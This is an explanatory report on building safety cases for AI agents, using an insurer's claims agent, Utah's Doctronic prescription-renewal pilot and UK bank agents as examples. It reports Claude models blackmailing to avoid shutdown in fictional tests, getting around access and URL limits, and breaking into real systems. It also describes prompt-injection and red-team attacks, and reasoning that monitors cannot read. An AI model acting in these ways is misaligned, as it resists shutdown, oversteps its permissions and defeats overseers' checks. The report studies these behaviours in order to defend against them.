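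| Look up a policy and reply | Policy database; claim files; email | The agent opens another claimant's file, by mistake or because a message asks it to | A stranger learns someone's address or losses | **Limit:** access only to the file for the current claim; email only to the address in that file. **Detect:** filter on outgoing email | Testers put invented customers in other files and search all tool calls and emails for their details | Someone has already put a document in the wrong file | Head of customer records |
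| Settle a small water claim | Photos; repair prices; payment tool; claim status | After a flood, the agent pays for visible damage and closes the claim, as it does after a burst pipe | People go without money for damage that appears weeks later | **Limit:** no closing of claims from areas with a flood warning; a cap on total daily payments. **Detect:** alert when claims from one area rise sharply | Testers replay claims from past floods and from other disasters that the developers have not seen | A local flood occurs without an official warning | Head of claims |

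Each row needs its own owner, because the three heads of department would notice different kinds of trouble.

### Instructions hidden in a document

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent safety and security, describes how attackers use web pages and documents to take control of agents that have tools. The red team for the insurer's agent would try to obtain a payment this way, much as another red team tried to manipulate Doctronic, an agent that renews prescriptions in Utah.

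The red team's results can depend on which model it attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model that the company released with two sets of safeguards. According to the blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, every successful attack in the card's tests ran on a fallback model, which takes over when the safeguards intervene. This is one blogger's reading of the card, but a red team can easily test for the same weakness. If the insurer's system sometimes hands a suspicious claim to a second model, the red team should attack both.

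The payment limits apply whichever model is running. An outsider cannot redirect money to a new account, and a dishonest policyholder can gain at most £500 from a claim. The policyholder could submit several claims, though, so the insurer would also need a limit per policy.

### Another claimant's file

Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. A specially written email could cause the assistant to expose sensitive data without the recipient clicking on anything. Security researchers reported the flaw in 2025, and Microsoft fixed it. Like Copilot, the insurance agent would be able to read messages from strangers, open private files and send email.

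An agent may also exceed its permissions when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that its Claude models worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In another case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact. The insurer can't tell from these individual cases how often a claims agent would open the wrong file, so it would have to measure that itself.

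They do support having the insurer give the agent a temporary login for each claim, which opens only that claim's file. This would be safer than telling the agent to open only the file it needs, because that protection would depend on the agent following the instruction. If the agent tried to open a neighbour's claim to help it assess the damage, the database would refuse the request.

### A habit carried into a flood

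Paying for the visible damage and closing the claim works well after a burst pipe, but after a flood, damp and contamination may appear in the walls weeks later. The agent could handle thousands of ordinary claims correctly and then close hundreds of flood claims too early in a single week. Every payment might be under the £500 limit on individual payments, so the limit would not prevent this.

In 2026, unsafe generalisation contributed to much more dramatic incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A configuration mistake in the test environment had given the models internet access, and the testers had deliberately switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Breaking into systems was acceptable inside the test but harmful outside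 it. Anthropic blames both poor operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

Training a model to behave well in one situation does not necessarily make it behave well in others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in fictional tests where the alternative was being shut down. They concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations without tools, and it did not carry over well to situations in which the model could act.

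The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in scenarios much like the tests. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also contained careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on a much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked about as well on the tests and better on the audits.

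The insurer could make the same mistake without training a model. Suppose its developers add an instruction about floods and rerun the flood tests until the agent passes. They would know they had fixed the flood cases, but not whether the agent would recognise that a wildfire or subsidence also calls for different treatment. The map therefore includes disasters the developers have not seen. Kutasov and colleagues studied ethical dilemmas on older Claude models, so their results justify caution about tests but do not predict how an insurance agent will behave.

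The supplier's description of its training would not settle the matter either. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning for good behaviour could adopt different values in new situations because of documents about the intended values that the models had read earlier in training.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also gives evidence that corrections can work beyond the setting they were developed in. AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits and on larger models. But researchers already knew how to measure these problems. An insurer with good data on flood claims can do something similar for floods, but events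 that nobody has thought to include are harder to address.

Tests may also be unreliable if the model can tell it is being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, analysts' tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure is from the company's November 2026 system card, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* by cheema (2026), who complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The insurer can reduce the problem by testing with old claims in their original form, including spelling mistakes and blurred photos, and by checking a sample of live decisions.

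### Limiting the agent or detecting trouble

Some controls in the map limit what the agent can do. The payment system, for example, blocks a £501 payment whether the agent has been careless, confused or deceived. Other controls work only if they detect trouble. A filter has to distinguish a malicious document from an ordinary one, and an alert about rising claims helps only if someone responds in time.

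Qi and colleagues make a related distinction in their table of controls. Permission checks and sandboxes (closed environments for running software) apply when an agent acts. Anomaly detection applies later, when the system reviews the results and can no longer stop an email from being sent.

Human approval can be either kind. If the payment tool won't work until a member of staff approves the payment, the agent can't make the payment alone. But the protection depends on how carefully that person checks each request, and someone who sees 300 a day may approve them all.

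Limits need testing too. Anthropic's October report describes Claude using URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. A rule about which addresses an agent may open can fail if nobody checks where a shortened address leads. The insurer should likewise check whether a second tool, such as a general search function, gives the agent wider access to the claims database than the first.

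Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search this text for signs of trouble. This method may become less reliable as models improve. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, is concerned about it because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly, and on how behaviour generalises from training. Until such tools are available to customers, an insurer should not assume that an agent's written reasoning will show when it is about to mishandle a flood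 claim.

Detectors are still necessary because limits are crude. A rule that the agent may pay only the account on the policy blocks thieves, but it also blocks a claimant who has just changed banks. No simple limit can distinguish a genuine £400 claim from a false one.

### Why the insurer cannot simply multiply its controls

Suppose the insurer uses two filters to look for hidden instructions, and each misses 10% of malicious documents. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 1% will get past both:

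0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

This is correct only if the filters' mistakes are independent. The general formula is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Two filters that each miss 100 of the same 1,000 malicious documents can have different joint miss rates, depending on how many documents both miss. If their mistakes are independent, the second filter misses ten of the 100 that the first missed, and the joint rate is 1%. If it misses 40, the joint rate is 4%. If the 100 are all scanned pages that neither filter can read properly, the second may miss every one, and the joint rate would be 10%.

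Different filters are likely to fail on the same documents. Two companies may build theirs on the same underlying model or train them on the same published attacks. A document that defeats one filter may also be the result of many attempts to defeat filters in general.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that modelling the dependence between attacks and components remains an open problem. They measured the fall from 24.0% to 3.7% with two controls working together, which is more useful than multiplying separate rates. The total does not show whether the two controls tend to fail on the same requests, but an insurer could find out using their method of recording every run.

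The insurer should run both filters on the same set of attacks and count the documents that get past both. If none of 300 attacks got past both filters, the insurer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of attacks of that kind would.

Even a true 1% success rate may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting how many documents or claims one person can submit would reduce that chance even if neither filter improved.

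The same problem can affect the tests. If the insurer used one model both to block malicious documents and to judge whether the agent had resisted them, any attack the model failed to recognise would get through and then count as harmless. In their experiment with harmful requests, Ghosh and colleagues chose a judge from a different model family than the assistant's model, and did not use guard models as judges.

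A filter and a payment limit are less likely to fail together than two filters, because the payment limit doesn't depend on understanding the document. But limits can also share a weakness. In the insurer's system, the payment tool checks the bank account against the customer's record, and the email tool checks the address against the same record. If a fraudster persuades the call centre to change both details, the agent can send the money and the private file to the wrong person without breaking either rule. The insurer could prevent this by holding payments and private documents for a few days after any change to the record, and by sending a warning to the old address.

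## An agent that renews prescriptions: Doctronic in Utah

In the United States, a patient whose prescription has no refills left usually has to ask a doctor or other licensed clinician to renew it. In 2026, some patients in Utah could ask an AI agent instead. Doctronic built the agent and runs it under an agreement with the state, which waived some of its rules for the trial. Neither Doctronic nor the state has published a safety case. The agreement, the company's safety plan and the state's reports serve as a substitute, with enough detail to reconstruct much of the argument a safety case would contain.

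### The rules Utah set aside

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can temporarily relax a state rule so that a company can test a product the rule would otherwise block, if the agency responsible for the rule also signs the agreement. The state announced its pilot with Doctronic on 6 January 2026, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "draft", all the parties had signed it by 24 October 2025, and it was to last 12 months from then.

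Utah's licensing division agreed not to treat the agent's renewals as unlicensed practice, as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. The state also made exceptions to its laws on scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*. Patients kept their right to sue, and privacy law still applied in full.

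Utah could waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

### From request to renewal

A patient creates an account, proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The agent checks that the name matches, reads the drug and dose, and queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of the medicines pharmacies have dispensed. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.

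Otherwise, the agent asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has had side effects, new illnesses or recent lab tests. It checks for allergies and drug interactions, then applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician.

The agent may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances (drugs such as opioids that the law restricts because people misuse them). The agreement lists about 190 drugs the agent may renew, including contraceptives and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Patients can ask for a human at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer the renewal to one of Doctronic's physicians.

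Doctronic's proposal to the state relied on a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Deseret News (2026) rounded the figure to 99% when it reported the launch. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's less often, in 81% of cases. Both of Doctronic's co-founders co-wrote the study. The study also had the AI choose treatments for new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether a pill that someone has taken for two years still suits them.

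### How the physicians step back

The agreement reduces the physicians' role in three phases.

| Phase | Length in the signed agreement | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, after the renewal has gone out |
| Three | Rest of the pilot | 5–10% of renewals, once a month |

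Published accounts of phase two conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases, or about 100 of 1,000 patients. The state's April 2026 letter to its medical licensing board describes physicians reviewing prescriptions soon after the agent issues them, which is consistent with the agreement and would mean reviewing all 1,000.

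The state has since made phase one longer. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, pharmacies must now fill 250 prescriptions in a group of medicines before that group can move to phase two, and the office must approve the move. Previously, 250 prescriptions across all of the about 190 drugs on the list were enough, an average of little more than one per drug.

There is still no published pass mark. The agreement requires Doctronic to measure in phase one how many requests the agent approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The office writes that AI tools in its programme ordinarily have to reach a numeric rate of agreement with clinicians, which it publishes in the agreement, but Doctronic's signed agreement sets no minimum for any of the three measures. Readers therefore cannot tell whether 91% agreement is a pass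 or a failure.

### The five-month results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new lab work. Physicians reviewed every recommended renewal and agreed with 91%. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a lab result.

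A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare. Physicians also judged 69% of the agent's escalations appropriate and the other 31% overcautious.

Multiplying these percentages shows how common each kind of mistake was among all requests. Overcautious escalations made up about 9% (0.28 × 0.31). Renewals that the agent recommended and neither physician accepted made up about 2%:

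0.72 × 0.03 = 0.0216

At that rate, 10,000 requests would produce about 216 such renewals. Many of them might do no harm, since the physicians were asking for more information and had not necessarily found the prescription dangerous. About three months into the pilot, the office wrote in a status report on the web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its agent and its physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk".

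Neither news report gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If there were 250 requests, the agent would have recommended 180 renewals, and the first physician would have agreed with about 164 of them. The 95% interval for the true rate of agreement would run from about 86% to 94%, which is equivalent to disagreement on between one in seven and one in eighteen recommended renewals.

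Even that range may be too narrow. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many users come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. If the agent overlooks a patient's kidney disease, it may make the same mistake in all three renewals, so three renewals for one person provide less evidence than one each for three people.

### Who checked the agent

Physicians who work for Doctronic reviewed the agent, and the company needs good results to move to the next phase. They may have been scrupulous, but an outsider can't check that from the percentages. They also knew what the agent had recommended, so their agreement, like the tender reviewer's, is not independent.

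A larger problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent fails to ask about a recent hospital stay, its notes may look complete and the physician may approve the renewal. The 91% figure therefore measures whether the agent's recommendations follow from its notes, and is little evidence of whether those notes contain what a doctor would need to know.

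The state has begun an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, lists outside validation of the reported data among the changes to the pilot. Neither the slides nor Fierce Healthcare's report includes findings from the review. To fill the gaps in the five-month data, the reviewers would need to see patients' full medical records and make their own decisions before learning what the agent had recommended. They would also need to examine some renewals that the first physician had approved, because nobody reviewed those a second time.

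### Counting either physician's approval

The 97% figure is higher than the 91% figure because the second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had not agreed with the agent. This second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

The published numbers allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if two physicians had reviewed every case. The second physician sided with the agent in 6 of the 9 percentage points in dispute. If the two physicians apply the same standards and judge independently, then it should be equally common for the first to approve a renewal and the second to question it. That gives the following estimate for all recommended renewals:

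| | Second physician approves | Second physician does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First physician approves** | 85% | 6% |
| **First physician does not** | 6% | 3% |

Counting either physician's approval gives 97%, counting only the first physician's gives 91%, and requiring both gives 85%. The top row is an inference, and the second physician probably knew that a colleague had raised a concern, which may have affected the answer. But the counting rule can still change the result by 12 points without any change in the agent's behaviour.

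In the state's slides, the office tells the board that clinicians agree with the AI as often as with each other. The table is roughly consistent with this, since the two physicians would agree in 88% of cases. But agreement is no better a sign of good judgement here than it was for the tender reviewer.

### What 250 clean cases can show

Suppose physicians check 250 of the agent's recommendations and find none that would have caused serious harm. The true rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with this result, statisticians ask how high the rate p could be before a clean run of 250 became unlikely, with a probability of only 5%:

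(1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05

The solution is about 1.2%. The rule of three is a shortcut that divides three by the number of cases: 3 ÷ 250 = 0.012. At 1.2%, 10,000 renewals would include 120 serious errors.

If there were no serious errors among the 1,250 patients in the original first two phases, the upper limit on the serious error rate would fall to about 0.24%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a serious error. A state could reasonably accept a higher rate, especially if ordinary renewals are no safer, but Utah has not published the rate it would accept.

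The calculation also assumes that the physicians would recognise every serious error and that the reviewed cases resemble future ones. The new rule of 250 prescriptions per group helps with the second assumption, but common drugs could still make up most of a group. If only five of the 250 prescriptions are for a rarely used drug, finding no serious errors in those five is still compatible with a serious error rate of up to 45% for that drug.

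The absence of reported incidents in phase one is much weaker evidence than 250 clean checks, because a physician can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. A lack of injuries therefore shows how safe the agent and the physician are together. In phase three, nobody will check most renewals before patients take the medicine, so the evidence for that phase has to come from what the agent recommended in phase one, including the recommendations that physicians stopped.

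### What a 10% sample can miss

In phase three, physicians would review between 5% and 10% of renewals each month. Suppose an update introduces a fault that affects ten renewals, perhaps because the agent stops recognising one brand name in its check for drug interactions. With 10% sampling, the chance that at least one of the ten is in the sample is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

If a fault affects ten renewals and physicians review a 10% sample, there is a 35% chance that they see none of the ten. With 5% sampling, that chance rises to about 60%. The fault would have to affect 29 renewals to have a 95% chance of appearing in a 10% sample at least once, or 59 renewals with 5% sampling.

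The physician also has to notice the fault. If the physician recognises it in four out of five reviewed cases, the chance of catching it among ten affected renewals falls from 65% to 57%. Because the review is monthly, a patient with a 30-day supply may have taken most of the pills before anyone looks at the case.

Random sampling works well for finding common faults and gives an unbiased estimate of the agent's error rate. To find rare and dangerous faults, Doctronic could also review every renewal of certain kinds, such as those for blood thinners or those in the first weeks after an update. The agreement already includes a quarterly analysis of escalated cases, but this could miss a fault that makes the agent approve too readily, because the agent would then escalate fewer cases.

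### Updates during the trial

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications now that it has data on overcautious escalations. That would help patients who had to wait unnecessarily, but it would also change the agent that the physicians had been checking. A version that escalates less often may approve some renewals that need a physician's review, along with some that were escalated unnecessarily.

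The office seems aware of the danger. According to TechTarget, the office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was not rushing to reduce it. But the agreement does not specify a model version or require the count of 250 to restart after a significant update. In its safety plan, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic promises regular updates and says it will feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training.

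Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law professor who belongs to Utah's advisory group on healthcare AI, discusses the pilot in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). TechTarget reports that she warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without facing the scrutiny the tool received at the start.

### Tricking the public chatbot

Doctronic also offers a free chatbot that answers health questions. Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, attacked it and got it to give unsafe medical output. The reply to Mindgard's findings was that text from the public chatbot cannot authorise a prescription. In its status report, the office acknowledged that an outside red team had found potential vulnerabilities, but concluded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users substantially less likely. It added that hard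 stops prevent the agent from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation.

The reply is a good answer to the fear that someone could talk the chatbot into prescribing opioids. Like the payment limit on the insurance agent, a fixed list of drugs works even if the model has been fooled. If the list also prevents dose changes, an attacker can at most get another supply of an ordinary medicine.

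That answer is weaker for the medicines on the list. The renewal agent also reads text and images that patients supply, and if it uses the same model as the chatbot, similar tricks may work on it. A patient could edit the photo of a label, or type instructions that lead the agent to skip a safety question (a prompt injection). The Surescripts check should expose most false labels, but the agreement describes what happens when Surescripts shows a newer prescription, not what happens when it shows none.

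A patient can also lie. Someone who takes a blood thinner and doesn't want to see a doctor can deny any unusual bruising, and no security test will prevent that. But a red team could measure the technical part of the risk by attacking the renewal process with altered labels and contradictory answers, then counting how many bad renewals would have reached a pharmacy.

### The licensing board's objections

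On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because the prescriber has to consider side effects, new drug interactions and whether the dose is still right. A patient who keeps renewing without a proper assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

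The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the pilot included many of their changes. Because a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal, the state considered that the programme was operating at the normal standard of care. It also pointed out that the board's role is advisory, and complained that the 11 of its 14 members who signed the letter had acted outside a public meeting.

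The state's argument about physician review is sound for phase one, but the agreement is designed to end that review. In a letter to the office in May, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) warned that human review would become episodic. The American College of Physicians wrote to the board's chair that AI should complement physicians' judgement and not replace it. The agreement also lends some support to the board's complaint about consultation, because it presents the pilot as a chance for the board to learn and promises to share the benchmark results with the board.

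Relations have since improved. The board set up a working group on AI that meets regularly with the office, and the state has invited members to examine the pilot's data and help assess new proposals.

### The medical record the agent may not see

Critics also objected that the agent could renew a prescription without the patient's medical record. In May, the office conceded much of their argument in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has received, but the doctor's record may also contain lab results, blood pressure readings and a note that the doctor has stopped a drug. Surescripts may still show that prescription as active, so the agent could renew it.

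The office considered requiring Doctronic either to retrieve the patient's record or to give the patient a free telehealth appointment. It rejected this because patients without a regular doctor might lose access, citing an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah don't have one. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their record or take the appointment, and note the reason if they decline both.

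The memorandum justifies this partly by describing the drug list as excluding drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and the memorandum gives kidney tests for metformin and thyroid tests as examples of useful information in a medical record. It later proposes that patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill, and that patients on some blood thinners have current lab values on file before the agent releases a renewal.

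Those proposals are a better safeguard than the general description of the list. They also include screening questions about bleeding, with any worrying answer sent to a physician, and regular appointments for patients on several higher-risk drugs. The office has removed two medicines from the list, flecainide (for irregular heart rhythms) and butalbital (an ingredient in some headache pills).

### Who answers for a bad renewal

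Every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office writes that these physicians are responsible for what the AI does and that their licensing standards are "untouched". But under the agreement, the licensing division will not enforce its rules on unlawful or unprofessional conduct against a physician who relies on the agent, has no direct contact with the patient and takes part only as the named prescriber. A patient could still sue, but the physician is less professionally accountable than a prescriber normally would be.

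The office also found clauses in Doctronic's terms of service that denied liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting the pilot from the cap. The office now says that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry suitable insurance or insure themselves. Doctronic has a malpractice policy for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), but Mello told the outlet that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor.

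### The public documents as a safety case

Doctronic promises in its proposal that the agent will maintain "clinical equivalency" with ordinary care. A safety case can use this as its main claim, stating that for Utah residents with a verified prescription for a listed drug, renewal by the agent is at least as safe as renewal in the usual way. The table divides this claim into smaller ones and marks what is missing from the public documents.

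| Claim | Support in the public documents | Missing link |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays within its permitted tasks | Fixed drug list; hard stops for controlled substances | Results of attacks on the renewal process itself |
| It has the facts it needs | Label, Surescripts record, patient's answers | Dependable access to lab results and doctors' notes |
| Its recommendations are sound | Physicians agreed with 91% | Number of cases, findings from outside reviewers, a pass mark |
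| It passes difficult cases to physicians | Physicians judged 69% of escalations appropriate | How many difficult cases it failed to pass on |
| It remains safe with less review | Three phases, with state approval before phase two | An acceptable rate of serious errors, and a rule for returning to an earlier phase |
| The evidence survives updates | Logs of every decision; monthly reports to the state | A fixed version, and a rule for repeating the checks |
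| It is at least as safe as ordinary renewal | A description of how doctors and pharmacists renew | The error rate of ordinary renewals |

The office has thought most about how the agent compares with ordinary care. It argues in its memorandum that doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. It also cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with people not taking medicines as prescribed. If the agent helps people stay on their medicines, stopping the pilot could also cause harm.

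This is a reasonable argument for running a trial, but nobody has measured either side of the comparison. The office acknowledged in its status report that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The five-month figures also don't compare the agent with ordinary doctors, since they record only how Doctronic's physicians judged its recommendations. The office could collect a few hundred ordinary renewals from Utah clinics, mix them with the agent's, and have outside physicians assess them all without knowing which were the agent's.

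The agreement's best features help the office respond to problems if somebody notices them. The state can end the pilot at any time and for any reason. Doctronic has to report complaints and any harm it learns of, and patients receive a contact at the state before they use the agent.

### After the first year

Seven months after the announcement, the pilot was still in phase one. In late October 2026, the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* listed the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026 and mentioned no extension, which would require a separate decision. The signed agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, but the office now says it may grant up to two extensions.

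On 6 October, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the state had approved three more pilots, which could eventually allow AI to provide care plans and medications without human review. The programme now also covers Nolla Health, whose AI may diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams. That agent will need a different safety case from Doctronic's, because no doctor has examined the patient and chosen the medicine beforehand.

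## Agents in banks: what financial regulators ask firms to show

Financial regulators in the UK expect banks to apply existing rules to agents, whereas Utah suspended some of its rules to try out one company's agent. The UK regulators require a bank to show that it meets several general duties rather than produce a safety case. These duties cover most parts of a safety case, but none of them requires the bank to join those parts into one argument.

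Suppose a bank wants to offer customers an agent that manages household bills. The agent reads the customer's account, works out which bills are due, moves money out of savings to cover them, and pays companies the customer has paid before. It can make payments of up to £200 without asking. It could save people a lot of late fees, but it could also spend money a customer had put aside for a tax bill, or miss a mortgage payment and damage the customer's credit record.

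### What the FCA expects

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers. On 24 November 2026 it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers banks, technology companies and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they build an AI system or buy it. The firm must show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and what controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress.

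The bill agent might come under stress on the last working day of the month, when thousands of rents fall due and the payment system slows down. An agent that retries every payment it cannot confirm could pay some rents twice, an error that tests on an ordinary day would probably miss.

The FCA also expects firms to establish how customers authorise transactions and whether they understand how much authority they have handed over. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the regulator's separate guidance for consumers describes several approaches, such as approving each transaction or letting the agent work within limits set beforehand. The bill agent combines these two, with £200 as the dividing line. Clear limits of this kind are also the main point of O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026).

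Some customers will use their own agents to deal with the bank. The FCA asks banks to work out how they would know that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, and what the agent may do. A bank also has to consider whether to accept a payment ordered by such an agent, and who would bear the loss if the payment was wrong. The bank's risk map therefore needs to include agents that the bank did not build or choose.

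*UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports the FCA's warning that a company cannot avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. Whether a company needs authorisation depends on what its product does, which can change. A budgeting app that only displays bills may need no authorisation, but its owner has to check again before adding a button that pays them. The owner should also revisit the app's safety case when adding the button.

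### The examples of good and poor practice

A month earlier, on 19 October, the FCA had published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, contact with industry and AI testing programmes. The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

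Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to produce evidence. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect the FCA to act on failings it has detected at more than 200 companies. But David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues that firms can learn little from the findings about what the FCA expects (Rundle, 2026, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). If Rundle and the lawyers quoted in Law360 are right, the FCA may soon enforce a standard that banks find hard to identify in advance.

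In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI could cause harm. A manager deciding whether to launch the bill agent needs to know that level. Testing the agent on 50,000 past bills gives more assurance than testing it on 500, but the manager has to decide how much testing is enough.

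### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The FCA's call for views, *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026), confirmed that the regulator did not plan extra rules for AI. Mills's final report, published on 6 July, does not change any rules, but the law firm Freshfields expects it to influence what supervisors ask (*From assistant to decision-maker*, 2026).

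Mills describes five roles a person can have alongside an AI system: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator uses the AI as a tool, while an observer watches the results as the AI acts within limits people set in advance. The bill agent's customer is an observer for a £60 water bill and an approver for a £900 rent payment. The bank should therefore classify each task separately, because a single label for the whole agent would hide its riskiest work.

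The review favours more automation for routine actions that are easy to reverse, and stronger human control over high-value or consequential ones. It also questions whether human approval works as a safeguard when reviewers lack the information to challenge the AI. Mills wants firms to put less weight on checks at launch and more on live monitoring, because a model may change or receive different inputs later. He also wants them to keep records that let someone reconstruct the basis for a decision. If the agent skipped a mortgage payment, for example, the bank should be able to find out whether it misread the date, expected a salary that never arrived, or received an error from the payment system.

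Four of the recommendations bear directly on safety cases for agents. Mills suggests that the FCA should:

- keep clarifying how its rules on accountability and consumer protection apply as AI systems gain autonomy;
- build a structured capability, based in its AI Lab, to assess models and systems used in finance;
- lead work on a trusted framework for authorising agents, identifying them and establishing who is accountable for them;
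- consider asking the government for stronger powers over technology suppliers on which the financial system depends.

The third would help with customers' own agents. According to Freshfields, Mills thinks a bank that cannot allocate responsibility for another company's agent will probably require a person to confirm every step. That would protect the bank, but the customer would lose most of the benefit of the agent.

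### How existing duties fit into a safety case

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists several rules that already apply to AI in banks. They include the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named executives answerable for their parts of the business, and SS1/23, a supervisory statement on managing the risks of models. Banks also answer to two regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises their financial soundness. The table matches the main duties to the parts of a safety case.

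| Duty | Part of a safety case it can supply | What the bank might show for the bill agent | What remains open |
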